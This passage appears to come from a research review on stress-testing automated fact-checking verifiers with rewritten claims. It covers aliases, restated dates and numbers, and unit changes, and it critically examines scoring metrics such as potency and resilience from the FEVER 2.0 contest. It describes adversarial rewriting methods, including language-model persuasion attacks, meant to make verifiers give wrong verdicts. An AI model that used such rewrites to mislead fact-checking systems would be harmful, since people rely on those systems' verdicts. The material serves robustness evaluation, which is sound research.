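No large study seems to have replaced names in claims with aliases and measured how a verifier's labels changed. Two recent studies cover separate parts of the problem, one on finding evidence under another name and the other on recalling facts without evidence.

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied dense retrievers, which turn a query and each document into lists of numbers and score how well they match. They used 250 questions, each with a document containing the answer. They changed only the name in the question and document, comparing matching pairs, such as "US" and "US", with mismatched pairs, such as "US" and "United States". The retrievers scored exact matches higher in every combination.

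The results are t-statistics, the average difference in score divided by its standard error, and values above 1.97 are statistically significant. When the question used the short name, documents that also used it scored higher on average than those with the long name, with t-statistics of 14.37 and 16.62 for the retrievers Contriever (in a version trained on search data) and Dragon+. Dividing these by the square root of 250, the number of pairs, gives average differences of about 0.9 and 1.05 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the document with the matching name scored higher in roughly 82% of pairs for Contriever and 85% for Dragon+.

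That is a strong preference, but it does not show how often an alias makes a search fail. Fayyaz and colleagues compared two versions of the same document, whereas in a real search the right page competes with pages about other things, so it could lose some of its score and still come first. Also, many of their variants are abbreviations or different spellings, which may be easier to match than "swamp deer" and "barasingha".

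In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models factual questions without giving them any evidence. They took alternative names from Wikipedia redirects, such as the one from "NYT" to "The New York Times". This gave 15,888 pairs of questions that differ only in the name. In one example, a model correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym Jack Back.

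Changes of spelling, punctuation or accents affected the answers least, and aliases and abbreviations affected them most. Initials such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Some answers also changed from wrong to right. The results matter most for verifiers that rely on a language model's memory when their search fails. The results do not show whether the same models would connect two names after reading a sentence that gives both.

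### Choosing aliases for a test

Wikidata, a database of facts connected to Wikipedia, is an obvious source of aliases, but its lists are short. The *Survey on English Entity Linking on Wikidata* (2021) gives a median of about four labels and aliases per item, not all of them useful for identifying things in text. Delpeuch's *OpenTapioca* (2019) reports that Wikidata listed "Trump" as an alias for Donald Trump but not "Cameron" for David Cameron. Editors add aliases mainly to make items easier to find, not to record every name in use.

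Wikipedia redirects offer more variety but need filtering, since some lead from a book to its author. Nishida and colleagues kept only redirects in 33 categories that clearly represent other ways of writing a name. Redirects are also a poor test for any verifier that looks up names through Wikipedia, because the redirect takes it to the right page.

A program cannot work out nicknames such as "pink city" from the spelling of the official name. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (2026), a study of location search, uses one language model to suggest aliases and a separate verifier to check them. A tester could use the same method, with a person making the final check.

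Common and rare aliases test different abilities. In the study by Nishida and colleagues, accuracy tended to be higher for names that appear often in the training text, and for things that appear often under any name. A verifier may therefore recognize "NYC" from memory, while an obscure alias is more likely to show whether the verifier can use evidence to connect two names. But very rare aliases make claims unnatural. Chen and colleagues give the example of "The Big Cactus", a nickname for the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal that Wikidata lists as an alias. Evaluations should report results for common and rare names separately.

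The tester also has to check whether the evidence connects the two names. If no sentence in FEVER's Wikipedia text does, a strict annotator would label the rewritten claim NOT ENOUGH INFO, even though both names refer to the same thing. The simplest solution is to use only aliases that appear in the text and add the linking sentence to the gold evidence.

When several things share an alias, the rest of the claim must make clear which one is meant. Chen and colleagues used only facts that distinguish one person or thing from others with the same name. "Abe Lincoln played the trombone" meets this condition, but a claim about where Abe Lincoln was born does not. Claims that remain ambiguous should be left out, because a verifier's verdict on them could reasonably change.

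Even an alias that belongs to only one person can change a claim's meaning. "Murda Beatz's real name is Shane Lee Lindstrom" becomes trivially true if the tester replaces the stage name with the real one. Pseudonyms are also risky in claims about published work, since "Jack Back released the song" may suggest that the song came out under that name. These claims need checking by hand.

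## Restating dates and numbers

When a tester restates a claim's dates or numbers, the verifier only has to calculate or compare, which many verifiers do badly. It can connect "in 2001" with "4 years before 2005" by subtraction alone, whereas it has to find or remember the fact that "barasingha" and "swamp deer" name the same animal. The tester can therefore work out exactly which rewrites keep the meaning, and the evidence for the original claim still settles the new one.

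### Three ways to restate a date

Hidey and colleagues chose to focus on dates after looking at FEVER claims on which the UNC, UCL and Athene systems gave different verdicts. Dates, amounts and percentages were the most common kinds of named item in those claims. Only 17.81% of FEVER's development claims contain a date, so the dataset tests dates lightly.

Their program finds claims with "in" followed by a date and writes seven new claims from each, using arithmetic, ranges and dates put into words. The table shows these methods applied to "in 2001". The example with "between" comes from Thorne and colleagues, who ran the contest.

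| New wording | Method | Years that make it true | Compared with "in 2001" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 years before 2005" | arithmetic | 2001 | same meaning |
| "before 2008" | range | 2007 and earlier | weaker |
| "between 1999 and 2003" | range | 1999 to 2003 | weaker |
| "in the first decade of the 21st century" | words | 2001 to 2010 | weaker |

The three weaker versions are sure to keep the old label only when the original claim is supported.

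A program can also produce doubtful claims when a date falls at the edge of a period. The 21st century strictly began in 2001, but many people count its first decade from 2000 to 2009, so they would disagree with the strict count about events in 2000 and 2010. Similarly, "between 1999 and 2003" may or may not include 1999 and 2003. A tester can avoid these disputes by choosing periods that keep the true date away from the edges. Rewriting a date as arithmetic also needs care if the original gives a month, because "4 years before 2005" is less precise than "in June 2001".

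### What the date rewrites did to verifiers

On average, the contest systems failed to earn a FEVER score on 59% of the 49 supported date claims, 80% of the 129 refuted ones and 46% of the 80 labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. With seven rewrites per original, these 258 claims could come from as few as 37 originals, so they provide less independent information than 258 unrelated claims would.

Refuted claims are probably the hardest because the verifier must do a calculation to see the conflict. Suppose the evidence dates an event to 2003 and the claim puts it "4 years before 2005". Neither text contains the year 2001, so a verifier that does not subtract has no clear contradiction to find. On a supported claim, the same verifier may still answer SUPPORTED because the other words match.

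Failing to calculate is a less likely explanation for the errors on the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. If Wikipedia does not give the date, there is nothing to compare, and the verifier only has to recognise that the date is missing. Some of these claims may have misled the systems even before the date was restated.

Thorne and colleagues counted only the date claims that they judged correct, which left 94. Across eight systems, the average label accuracy was 34.18% and the average FEVER score was 27.53%. Label accuracy varied less between systems on these claims than on any other type in the contest, with a spread of 4.50 points. The systems had quite different designs, so they probably shared a weakness. Guessing would also give an accuracy of about a third.

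As with the word replacements, neither set of results includes the unmodified claims. The eight systems' average FEVER score was about 31 points lower than on the ordinary 2018 test claims, but this probably exaggerates the effect of rewriting. Hidey and colleagues chose dates because good systems already disagreed about claims that contained them, so the originals may have been harder than average. The results also combine all three methods, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the arithmetic version, the only one that restates the claim without weakening it.

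A cleaner test would use three versions of each claim:

- "Bullitt came out in 1968" is SUPPORTED.
- "Bullitt came out 4 years before 1972" is also SUPPORTED.
- "Bullitt came out 4 years before 1973" is REFUTED, because it gives the year as 1969.

A verifier that answers SUPPORTED to all three is ignoring the date. If it gets only the first right, it is probably getting the calculation wrong.

### Comparing dates by rule

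Hidey and colleagues considered neural networks unreliable with numbers, so they added a step that compares dates by rule after the network has chosen its evidence and label. The step works as follows:

1. A program splits the claim and the selected evidence sentences into verbs and the phrases attached to them. It discards the results that contain no date.
2. If several evidence sentences remain, the system uses the one it ranked highest.
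3. The wording of the claim determines the rule. For a period, the system checks whether the evidence date falls inside it. For "x years before" or "x years after", it does the sum and compares the result with the evidence date. For a plain "before", "after" or "in", it compares the two dates directly.
4. The outcome of the comparison sets the label.

One example is the claim that Soviet Latvia was "a republic of the Soviet Union 3 years after 2009". The system adds 3 to 2009 and gets 2012, which does not match the date 1991 in the evidence, so the label is REFUTED.

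That is the right answer, but the rule could easily give a wrong one for a similar claim. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, so that date marks the end of a period. If the claim said "6 years before 1991", the date would work out to 1985, when Latvia was still a Soviet republic. The rule as described would compare 1985 with 1991, find a mismatch and answer REFUTED again. It works better for events that happen once, such as a film's release, than for situations that last for years.

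On the date claims released for development, the full system and the baseline had the same evidence recall:

| System | Evidence recall | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 79.59% | 30.99% | 27.46% |
| Full system | 79.59% | 53.52% | 42.25% |

These percentages fit a set of 142 claims, 98 of them supported or refuted. Each system would then have found complete evidence for 78 of the 98, while the full system would have gotten 76 labels right and the baseline 44. Better retrieval is therefore unlikely to explain the 32 extra correct labels, although the two systems may not have found evidence for the same 78 claims. Both also had lower recall here than on ordinary FEVER development claims, where the baseline reached 87.5% and the full system 90.84%.

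The two systems also choose their evidence and labels differently, so the gap in label accuracy does not isolate the effect of the date step. The baseline selects sentences and then classifies them once. The full system predicts a label after each sentence it selects and averages those predictions.

In a separate experiment that comes closer to isolating the date step, Hidey and colleagues switched it off and ran the otherwise unchanged system on all 1,174 development claims from the contest. Recall stayed at 63.28%, but label accuracy fell from 48.13% to 45.14%, a net loss of 35 correct labels. If most of the lost labels were on date rewrites, which seems likely, the step explains most or all of the 32-label advantage over the baseline. The FEVER score fell by 1.45 points, or 17 claims, so about half of the step's net gain in labels came without a complete set of gold evidence. The system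 may have taken some of its dates from sentences outside that evidence.

The improvement is also weaker evidence about dates in general than it seems, because the same researchers wrote both the rewrites and the rules that undo them. The step cannot help when a claim gives no date to calculate with. One such claim is that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup, an ice hockey tournament, was born before the tournament's first edition. The full system found the pages for the tournament and the player, Bobby Orr, but did not conclude that his birth in 1948 came first. Both systems had a label accuracy of 3.33% on claims of this kind, which are new claims rather than rewrites.

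Hidey and colleagues also suggest rewording claims to resemble those in FEVER before passing them to the verifier. Changing "4 years before 2005" back to "in 2001" before retrieval would help with retrieval as well as the label, because the search would then use the year that appears in the evidence.

### Writing a number another way

Two studies on QuanTemp test a wider range of number formats. QuanTemp contains real claims from fact-checking organisations, and *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes its four categories as statistics, comparisons, intervals and dates. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) tested large language models without further training. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) also trained models on altered numbers. In both studies, the models received the evidence with the claim, so they did not have to retrieve it, and answered true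 or false.

Three of the changes keep a true claim true:

- **Digits to words** turns "3.5%" into "three point five percent" and keeps the meaning.
- **Approximation** turns "50 years" into "about 50 years". In 2025 the program also rounded, so that "1,025 dollars" became "about 1000 dollars".
- **Ranges** turn "25 percent" into "between 20 and 30 percent".

Approximations and ranges weaken a claim. People also disagree about how close "about" has to be, so the wording alone does not settle whether a rounded figure is accurate. The 2025 program rounded dates to the nearest decade, which would turn 2001 into "about 2000", and a careful verifier might reject that.

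The next table gives the 2025 results for true claims that should stay true. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out its reasoning before it answered. Each model had instructions but no worked examples.

| Model | Unaltered | Digits to words | Approximation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.69% | 79.81% | 60.69% | 43.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.54% | 71.76% | 68.24% | 61.70% |
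| Qwen3-32B | 84.35% | 85.88% | 73.53% | 62.23% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 85.99% | 85.02% | 79.39% | 78.24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 81.69% | 82.63% | 75.29% | 67.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 87.44% | 84.62% | 81.44% | 79.23% |
| GPT-4o | 80.00% | 80.28% | 68.82% | 55.32% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 76.15% | 77.00% | 75.29% | 73.40% |

Writing a number in words made little difference, changing accuracy by between −2.88 and +7.57 points across all eleven model settings. Ranges were much harder, with accuracy changes from −38.78 to +1.89 points. To accept a range, a model has to compare the number in the evidence with both ends, whereas it only has to recognise "twelve" and "12" as the same number. Models tested both with and without reasoning lost less accuracy on ranges when they reasoned, which suggests that they could make the comparison but often did not.

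Aarnes and Setty also tried a prompt with six worked examples in which the number in the claim did not match the evidence. The prompt helped the models reject changed numbers, but it also made them reject more numbers that were only restated. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning accepted 53.19% of the true range claims, against 81.92% of the unaltered ones. All six examples were false claims, so the models may have learned to distrust any number that looked different from the evidence.

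### Training on altered numbers

In 2026, Aarnes and Setty fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on QuanTemp claims with altered numbers. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model on only the original claims and another on a mix of originals and six kinds of alteration. They compared these with Qwen3 models that had not been fine-tuned and with the commercial models GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which is still its maker's newest.

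The middle columns of the table show accuracy on true claims whose number kept its value. Of these claims, 216 gave the number in words, 139 used "about" and 190 used a range. The last column shows accuracy on the same 216 claims after a program replaced the number with a different one written in words, making the correct answer "false".

| Model | Unaltered | Digits to words | "About" | Range | Different number in words |
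|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.12% | 81.43% | 77.04% | 82.39% | 86.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.71% | 74.65% | 70.80% | 74.33% | 86.05% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 85.55% | 82.30% | 77.44% | 81.01% | 78.89% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 86.35% | 87.44% | 80.51% | 85.29% | 69.59% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on originals | 95.83% | 95.83% | 96.40% | 95.26% | 7.41% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on all alterations | 93.18% | 91.20% | 89.21% | 93.16% | 96.30% |
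| Qwen3-8B, trained on digits to words | 95.45% | 94.91% | 71.94% | 34.21% | 97.22% |

The model trained on original claims had learned to recognise true claims without checking their numbers, so restating a number hardly affected it. Its accuracy on the restated claims stayed within 0.6 points of its accuracy on the unaltered ones. When the number itself changed, for example from "3.5%" to "six percent", the model still answered "true" more than nine times out of ten. The voice changes raised the same problem, because a model that ignored word order did well on passives. A test of number formats therefore needs changed numbers as well as restated ones, since the restated ones alone make this model look almost perfect.

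Training on all six alterations gave a better balance. The resulting model lost up to 4 points on restated numbers and rejected 96.30% of the different numbers written in words. A model trained only on changing digits to words became good at spotting different numbers but accepted only 34.21% of the true ranges, probably because it had learned to require the same number in the claim and the evidence. A model trained only on random replacements accepted just 18.42% of the true ranges.

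Small differences in the table are unreliable for several reasons. With 139 claims, chance can easily move a score by six or seven points, which is as much as "about" lowered the untrained Qwen3-8B's score. The unaltered column covers all 264 true claims in the test set, while each kind of rewrite covers only some. Aarnes and Setty also left out answers in the wrong format, which made up 16.19% of Gemini's answers on the restated claims and about 10% of the untrained Qwen3-8B's.

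The two studies disagree about how much harm ranges do. In the 2025 study, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 38.78 points without reasoning and 9.84 with it. In the 2026 study, it lost 0.38. Reasoning probably explains much of the difference, since the 2026 study ran its models with reasoning on. The rewrites may also have differed, because the 2025 study had 170 true claims with an approximation and the 2026 study had 139, even though both used the same dataset.

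Some of the range rewrites are also faulty. One example in the 2026 study turns "over 30 million filed" into "over 25–35 million filed", which has no clear meaning. The program replaced the number without accounting for the word "over" before it. A rule for ranges should skip numbers that follow "over", "under" or "at least".

### Changed numbers and the headline figures

The figures in Aarnes and Setty's abstracts come from tests on changed numbers, not restated ones. In 2026 they reported up to 98.7% for their trained models, 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 73.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each figure is an average over alterations that make a true claim false, such as substituting a random number, adding a minus sign or replacing the digits with "#" symbols. GPT-5.4 Pro scored between 86% and 94% when a different number or range replaced the original. Its average is much lower because it rejected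 only 17.00% of the claims with hidden digits and 39.22% of those with a minus sign.

Those results show whether a model notices that a claim has become false. They don't show that restating a number misleads a verifier. The drop of "up to 62%" in the 2025 study's abstract also comes from changed numbers, since no model in that study lost more than 39 points when a number was restated.

Aarnes and Setty assume that a false claim stays false when its number becomes an approximation or a range, but the weaker version can be true. If the claimed unemployment rate is 3.7% and the rate in the evidence is 3.5%, a range of 10% either side of the claimed figure gives "between 3.3 and 4.1 percent", which is true. It is hard to say how often this happens, because many QuanTemp claims are false for reasons other than a slightly wrong number. It could explain some of the "errors" on false claims with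 ranges, where most of the trained models did slightly worse than on unaltered false claims.

### Claims that set a limit

A claim containing a phrase such as "before 2008" or "more than $25 million" sets a limit, and verifying it means checking which side of the limit the evidence falls on. Aarnes and Setty tested this with VitaminC, a dataset that pairs the same claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an edit. They selected edits that changed a number, so that one version supports the claim and the other refutes it.

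After training on all six alterations, Qwen3-8B got both versions right for 54.45% of 5,227 pairs, compared with 84.25% without the training. The trained model treated "$24.9 million" as support for "grossed more than $25 million". It had learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal, which catches most altered numbers but fails to apply limits such as "more than". Explaining the mistake in the prompt recovered only about half of the loss.

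The model trained on both QuanTemp and VitaminC got 97.15% of the pairs and 98.20% of the QuanTemp claims right. Part of the untrained model's advantage over the first trained model may come from extra computation, because the untrained model wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning for each claim, while the trained models gave only a verdict.

A verifier that does well on number formats may still misjudge a claim that says "before 2008". Hidey and colleagues' date step avoids this error because its rules compare the dates exactly.

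### Units, decimal separators and the order of dates

The alterations in the 2026 study involve simple quantities in digits or words. Aarnes and Setty caution that success on these alterations does not guarantee success on unit conversions or date arithmetic.

*Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) concerns rewrites that change the unit or notation but not the physical quantity. It sorts summaries of evidence into correct ones and four kinds of error, such as a wrong scale ("92% conversion" changed to "9.2% conversion") or a unit that measures a different kind of quantity. A rewrite counts as correct if converting it with a table of units gives the same quantity as the evidence. Like the date step, this puts the two values into a common form before comparing them.

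Unit conversion often involves rounding, so it may not preserve meaning exactly. "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall" can become "The Eiffel Tower is 1,083 feet tall", but 1,083 feet is about 330.1 metres. Read strictly, evidence that the tower is exactly 330 metres tall would support only the first claim, though most people would accept the second too. Testers can avoid this problem by using exact conversions, such as 5 kilometres to 5,000 metres. If they include rounded conversions, they should set the permitted difference in advance and apply it to every claim.

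Decimal separators matter mostly for verifiers that work in several languages. "1.234" is slightly more than one in English, but in Spanish it can mean one thousand two hundred and thirty-four. Aarnes and Setty name separators as a difficulty that single-language research has not covered. They tested their models on Spanish claims but did not compare the two ways of writing decimals. On FEVER, changing "3.5%" to "3,5%" would break the rule that numbers must appear in a normal English format.

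Reordering a date preserves its meaning when the month is a word, as in "June 15, 2009" and "15 June 2009". An all-digit date may have two readings. "04/03/2009" means 4 March to a British reader and April 3 to an American one, so a verifier that changes its verdict may have read the date the other way. "15/06/2009" has one possible reading because there is no fifteenth month. A tester who wants all-digit dates can restrict them to days after the twelfth. The tester should also check that the evidence gives the full date, since a sentence that mentions only the year cannot settle the claim in either format.

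## Scoring an attack when some rewrites are faulty

A faulty rewrite can cause a verifier's correct answer to be scored as an error. One rule deleted "only" from "David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica" but kept the label REFUTED, so a verifier that answered SUPPORTED was marked wrong even though it was probably right. The more claims like this an attack produces, the more errors it seems to cause. In their 2019 comparison, Thorne and colleagues therefore multiplied each attack's error rate by the share of its claims that were sound, and called the result potency.

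### Potency

The formula for the potency of an attack a is:

Potency(a) = cₐ × (1/|S|) × Σₛ (1 − f(Ŷₛₐ, Yₐ))

- S is the set of tested verifiers, |S| is their number, and the sum runs over every verifier s in the set.
- Yₐ stands for the right answers to the attack's claims, and Ŷₛₐ for the answers that verifier s gave.
- f is a score between 0 and 1. Here it is the FEVER score, so 1 − f is the share of claims on which the verifier failed.
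- cₐ is the correctness rate, the share of the attack's claims that are grammatical, rightly labelled and within the task's rules.

Without cₐ, the formula gives raw potency, the average error rate. On claims generated by the hand-written rules, the FEVER scores were 56.36% for Papelo, 48.85% for UNC, 45.25% for UCL, 31.53% for Athene, and 20.72% and 18.32% for the two baselines. The average is 36.84%, so the raw potency is 63.16%. Blind annotation of about 100 of the claims gave a correctness rate of 89.5%, so the potency with cₐ included is 0.895 × 63.16% = 56.53%.

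| Claims | Raw potency | Correctness rate | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| Unaltered FEVER claims | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| SEARs, 9,999 claims | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| SEARs, 1,000 claims | 53.90% | 55.0% | 29.65% |
| SEARs, film reviews | 47.36% | 50.0% | 23.68% |
| WordNet paraphrases | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

The WordNet paraphrases caused the most errors and scored lowest, well below the unaltered claims. Only the hand-written rules scored higher than the unaltered claims.

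Potency counts every error, including those the verifiers would have made on the original claims, and the two baselines fail on most ordinary claims. The ranking therefore doesn't show that SEARs and WordNet made verification easier. An attack that defeated every verifier on every claim would still rank below the unaltered claims if fewer than 43% of its claims were sound. The ranking also depends on which verifiers are in the set. With only the four contest systems, and the originals of the rule-made claims used in place of the unaltered sample, the SEARs from 9,999 claims and the unaltered claims both have a potency of about 31%.

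The top-scoring attack did not rely on rewording alone either, because 42 of its 61 rules negate the claim. The label-preserving rules would probably have come first by themselves, provided that about as many of their claims were sound. In the earlier test by Thorne and Vlachos, the FEVER score, averaged over the six systems, fell by 17.5 points on the label-preserving rewrites and by 18.8 points on the mixture of all rules, though the two samples had different proportions of the three labels.

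### How often the sound claims misled the verifiers

Potency multiplies the error rate by the correctness rate to estimate what share of an attack's output is both sound and misleading. This assumes that verifiers fail equally often on sound and faulty claims, which is not guaranteed. A tester mostly wants to know how often verifiers fail on the sound claims, and potency does not measure that.

Thorne and colleagues do not report separate error rates for sound and faulty claims, but some arithmetic on their published figures sets limits. Let e be the raw potency, c the correctness rate, x the error rate on sound claims and y the error rate on faulty ones. Then:

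e = c·x + (1 − c)·y

Since y can be anything from 0 to 1, x lies between these two values:

- lowest x = (e − (1 − c)) / c
- highest x = e / c

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.

Out of 1,000 claims made with the hand-written rules, about 105 were faulty, and the average verifier failed on about 632. If it failed on all the faulty claims, its other 527 errors were on the 895 sound ones, an error rate of 59%. If it got all the faulty claims right, its error rate on the sound ones was 71%. Out of 1,000 WordNet paraphrases, about 660 were faulty, and the average verifier failed on about 656, so it could have failed on none of the 340 sound claims or on all of them.

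Each correctness rate is an estimate from about 100 claims. The next table gives a 95% interval for each rate, assuming a sample of 100, followed by the limits on x, first at the reported rate and then at the low end of the interval, where the limits are widest.

| Claims | Plausible correctness rate | Errors on sound claims | With the lowest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 82–94% | 59–71% | 55–77% |
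| Unaltered FEVER claims | 92–99% | 43–46% | 40–49% |
| SEARs, 9,999 claims | 53–71% | 33–93% | 20–100% |
| SEARs, 1,000 claims | 45–64% | 16–98% | 0–100% |
| SEARs, film reviews | 40–60% | 0–95% | 0–100% |
| WordNet paraphrases | 25–44% | 0–100% | 0–100% |

The hand-written rules are the only attack whose sound claims clearly caused more errors than ordinary claims. Even for these rules, using 1,000 claims in each test adds about three points of uncertainty to the error rate, and the two ranges would just meet in the unlikely case that all the sampling errors went the same way. For SEARs and the WordNet paraphrases, the published figures fit almost any conclusion, including that their sound rewrites were no harder than the originals.

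The ranges narrow if we also assume that verifiers fail at least as often on faulty claims as on sound ones, because x then cannot be higher than e. The assumption is plausible, since a wrong label turns a right answer into an error, though some faults, such as a missing plural, may not affect the verdict. The range for the SEARs from 9,999 claims then becomes 33–58%, and the range for the WordNet paraphrases becomes 0–66%. Both still include the rate for unaltered claims.

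Thorne and colleagues could have avoided most of this uncertainty by scoring the verifiers on the claims they had already annotated. About 34 of the WordNet paraphrases in their sample were sound. If a verifier had failed on 17 of these, its error rate on sound paraphrases would plausibly lie between 34% and 66%. That range is still wide, but much narrower than 0–100%.

### Potency in the FEVER 2.0 contest

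Thorne and Vlachos first defined potency a few months earlier, in a slightly different way. They proposed removing the faulty claims, calculating the verifiers' error rate on the rest and multiplying it by the share of claims that annotators had accepted. This "adjusted potency" gives the share of claims that are both sound and misleading, with no assumption about the faulty ones. It requires someone to read every claim, but Thorne and Vlachos read only 300 of 1,000 in their own trial. They reported scores of 56.32% for their rules and 44.12% for unaltered claims.

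The organisers of the 2019 contest annotated every submitted claim, so they could have used either definition. Thorne and colleagues give the later formula in the contest report, but Hidey and colleagues, who took part, describe adjusted potency as the potency of the correct examples. Dividing each team's adjusted potency by its correctness rate gives the raw potency. The last column applies the limits above, assuming that raw potency also covers faulty claims.

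| Submission | Correctness rate | Potency | Raw potency | Errors on sound claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 84.81% | 66.83% | 78.8% | 75–93% |
| Hidey and colleagues | 81.44% | 55.79% | 68.5% | 61–84% |
| Kim and Allan | 64.71% | 51.54% | 79.6% | 69–100% |
| Rule-based baseline | 82.33% | 49.68% | 60.3% | 52–73% |

Kim and Allan came third because annotators rejected a third of their claims. If raw potency covers only the sound claims, theirs were the hardest, by less than a point. Penalising faulty claims makes sense in a contest, because the organisers wanted to discourage careless submissions, but a tester who can simply discard the faulty ones has little reason to prefer an attack for its high correctness rate. Most of these submissions contain new or altered claims as well as rewordings, so none of the figures measures the effect of wording alone.

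### Resilience

Resilience scores a verifier instead of an attack. It is the verifier's average score over all the attacks in a set A, with each attack weighted by its correctness rate:

Resilience(s) = Σₐ cₐ × f(Ŷₛₐ, Yₐ) / Σₐ cₐ

Thorne and colleagues calculated it from five attacks, leaving out the unaltered claims. The next table compares it with each system's FEVER score on the original claims that the hand-written rules matched. These claims again stand in for an unaltered sample.

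| System | FEVER score before rewriting | Resilience | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 73.87% | 58.66% | 15.2 points |
| UNC | 68.77% | 51.09% | 17.7 points |
| UCL | 67.37% | 50.06% | 17.3 points |
| Athene | 62.76% | 43.98% | 18.8 points |
| Baseline with ESIM | 32.83% | 26.86% | 6.0 points |
| Baseline with decomposable attention | 27.73% | 22.28% | 5.5 points |

Resilience mostly reflects how good a verifier is at ordinary claims. All six systems rank in the same order on resilience as on the original claims. Thorne and colleagues emphasise that Papelo, fourth in the 2018 contest, came first in resilience, but it was also first on the original claims. Its rise therefore seems to come from being tested on different claims than in the contest, not from coping better with the attacks. The baselines have the lowest resilience and the smallest losses, because their scores were already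 low.

The choice of attacks also affects the result. Three of the five are versions of SEARs, which together carry 58% of the weight. Two of these use rules mined from UNC's mistakes, which puts UNC at a disadvantage. Counting only the SEARs from 9,999 claims would lower the resilience of the four contest systems by 4 to 6 points without changing their order.

The weights reduce the influence of attacks with many faulty claims, but those claims still count toward the score. A verifier therefore loses points when it correctly judges a mislabelled claim.

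A verifier can also gain resilience by giving every claim the same answer. The test sets had equal numbers of the three labels, so a program that always answered NOT ENOUGH INFO would have a resilience of 33.33%, above both baselines. In the FEVER 2.0 contest, resilience ranged from 11.06% for the baseline to 37.31% for Papelo. If the teams followed the rule that the three labels should be equally common, the same program would have scored higher than five of the eight verifiers, including UNC at 30.47%. Papelo tended to give this answer when a claim looked unfamiliar, so its first place should be interpreted with particular caution.

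### Comparing each rewrite with its original

Most of these problems disappear if the tester runs the verifier on both versions of each claim. Two sentences that differ only in the feature under test form a minimal pair. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017), the report on an earlier contest between teams that built systems and teams that tried to break them, calls this notion critical. The organisers found that some breakers had changed the sentence far more than intended, and recommended defining the pair clearly and checking that submissions conform.

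For each pair of original and rewrite, the verifier is right on both, wrong on both, right only on the original or right only on the rewrite. A verifier that gets 700 of 1,000 originals and 600 of their rewrites right may have lost 100 correct answers and gained none, or lost 180 and gained 80. Accuracy falls 10 points in both cases, but the verifier is much less stable in the second. The most useful figure is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, which is 14% in the first case and 26% in the second. The results should also include gains, because some changes are due to chance.

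The tester should then count only rewrites that pass a human check, though people need not read all of them. Suppose the verifier got 700 originals right but got 150 of their rewrites wrong. Annotators can read those 150 mixed with 150 of the other 550, without knowing which are which. If they accept 90 of the first group and 80% of the second, there are 90 real failures among about 530 sound rewrites, a failure rate of 17%. Without the check, the rate would have been 21%.

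Annotators can also record what is wrong with a rejected claim. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) describes a check of 690 claims that a language model had rewritten with 23 persuasion techniques. An annotator picked out the central fact in each claim, compared it with the gold evidence and gave a verdict. Fewer than 1.5% of the claims that failed the check had switched between true and false, so nearly all the failures had become undecidable. A tester can no longer use an undecidable claim to test rewording, but can give it its new label and see whether the verifier notices the change. With the claims spread evenly, each technique gets 30. If 27 of those are sound, the technique's true share of sound claims could be anywhere from 74% to 97%, so the study is better for spotting bad techniques than for ranking good ones.

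Wu and colleagues show how to put intervals on the results. They used a method called the paired bootstrap:

1. For each claim, subtract the verifier's score on the original from its score on the rewrite. With one verdict per version, this gives 1, 0 or −1.
2. Draw as many claims at random as there are in the test, allowing repeats, and average their differences.
3. Repeat the draw 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

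If one original has several rewrites, as with the hand-written rules, the tester should draw originals and keep each one's rewrites together. Otherwise, the interval will be too narrow.

Wu and colleagues compared accuracy 154 times, across eleven models, seven kinds of rewriting and two measures. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight of these comparisons would look significant by chance alone, so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of comparisons grows. A repeat of the test should use more than 1,000 draws, because 1,000 is too few to distinguish the very small probabilities that the correction requires.

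The intervals help us judge whether a result depends on the model that wrote the rewrites. In a smaller trial, Wu and colleagues had a second language model, Gemma 4 31B, rewrite the claims for the verifier Qwen3-VL 8B. Rewriting supported claims in a cautious tone raised the share of "support" answers by 5.6 points (interval 3.2 to 8.0), compared with 5.4 points (3.0 to 7.8) for the original rewriting model. Rewriting refuted claims to impress reviewers lowered the share by only 0.3 points with the second model, compared with 2.1 points with the original.

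The paper's main accuracy figures still include rewrites that changed the meaning. Annotators judged the meaning preserved in 74.5% of the rewrites meant to impress reviewers and in 90.0% of those with one decorative word, so the share of faulty rewrites differs between conditions.

### Similarity scores in place of annotators

Liu and colleagues note in their survey that there is still no standard way to evaluate attacks on claims. BODEGA, the benchmark by Przybyła and colleagues, handles faulty rewrites without annotators. Each time an attack changes the verifier's answer, it earns credit according to how similar the new text is to the original in meaning and spelling. The attack's score is the average credit over all texts. Unlike potency, which applies one rate to the whole attack, this score reduces the credit for each text separately by comparing it with its own original.

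The next table gives results on BODEGA's FEVER task, averaged over four classifiers.

| Attack | What it changes | Answers changed | Semantic score | Character score | BODEGA score |
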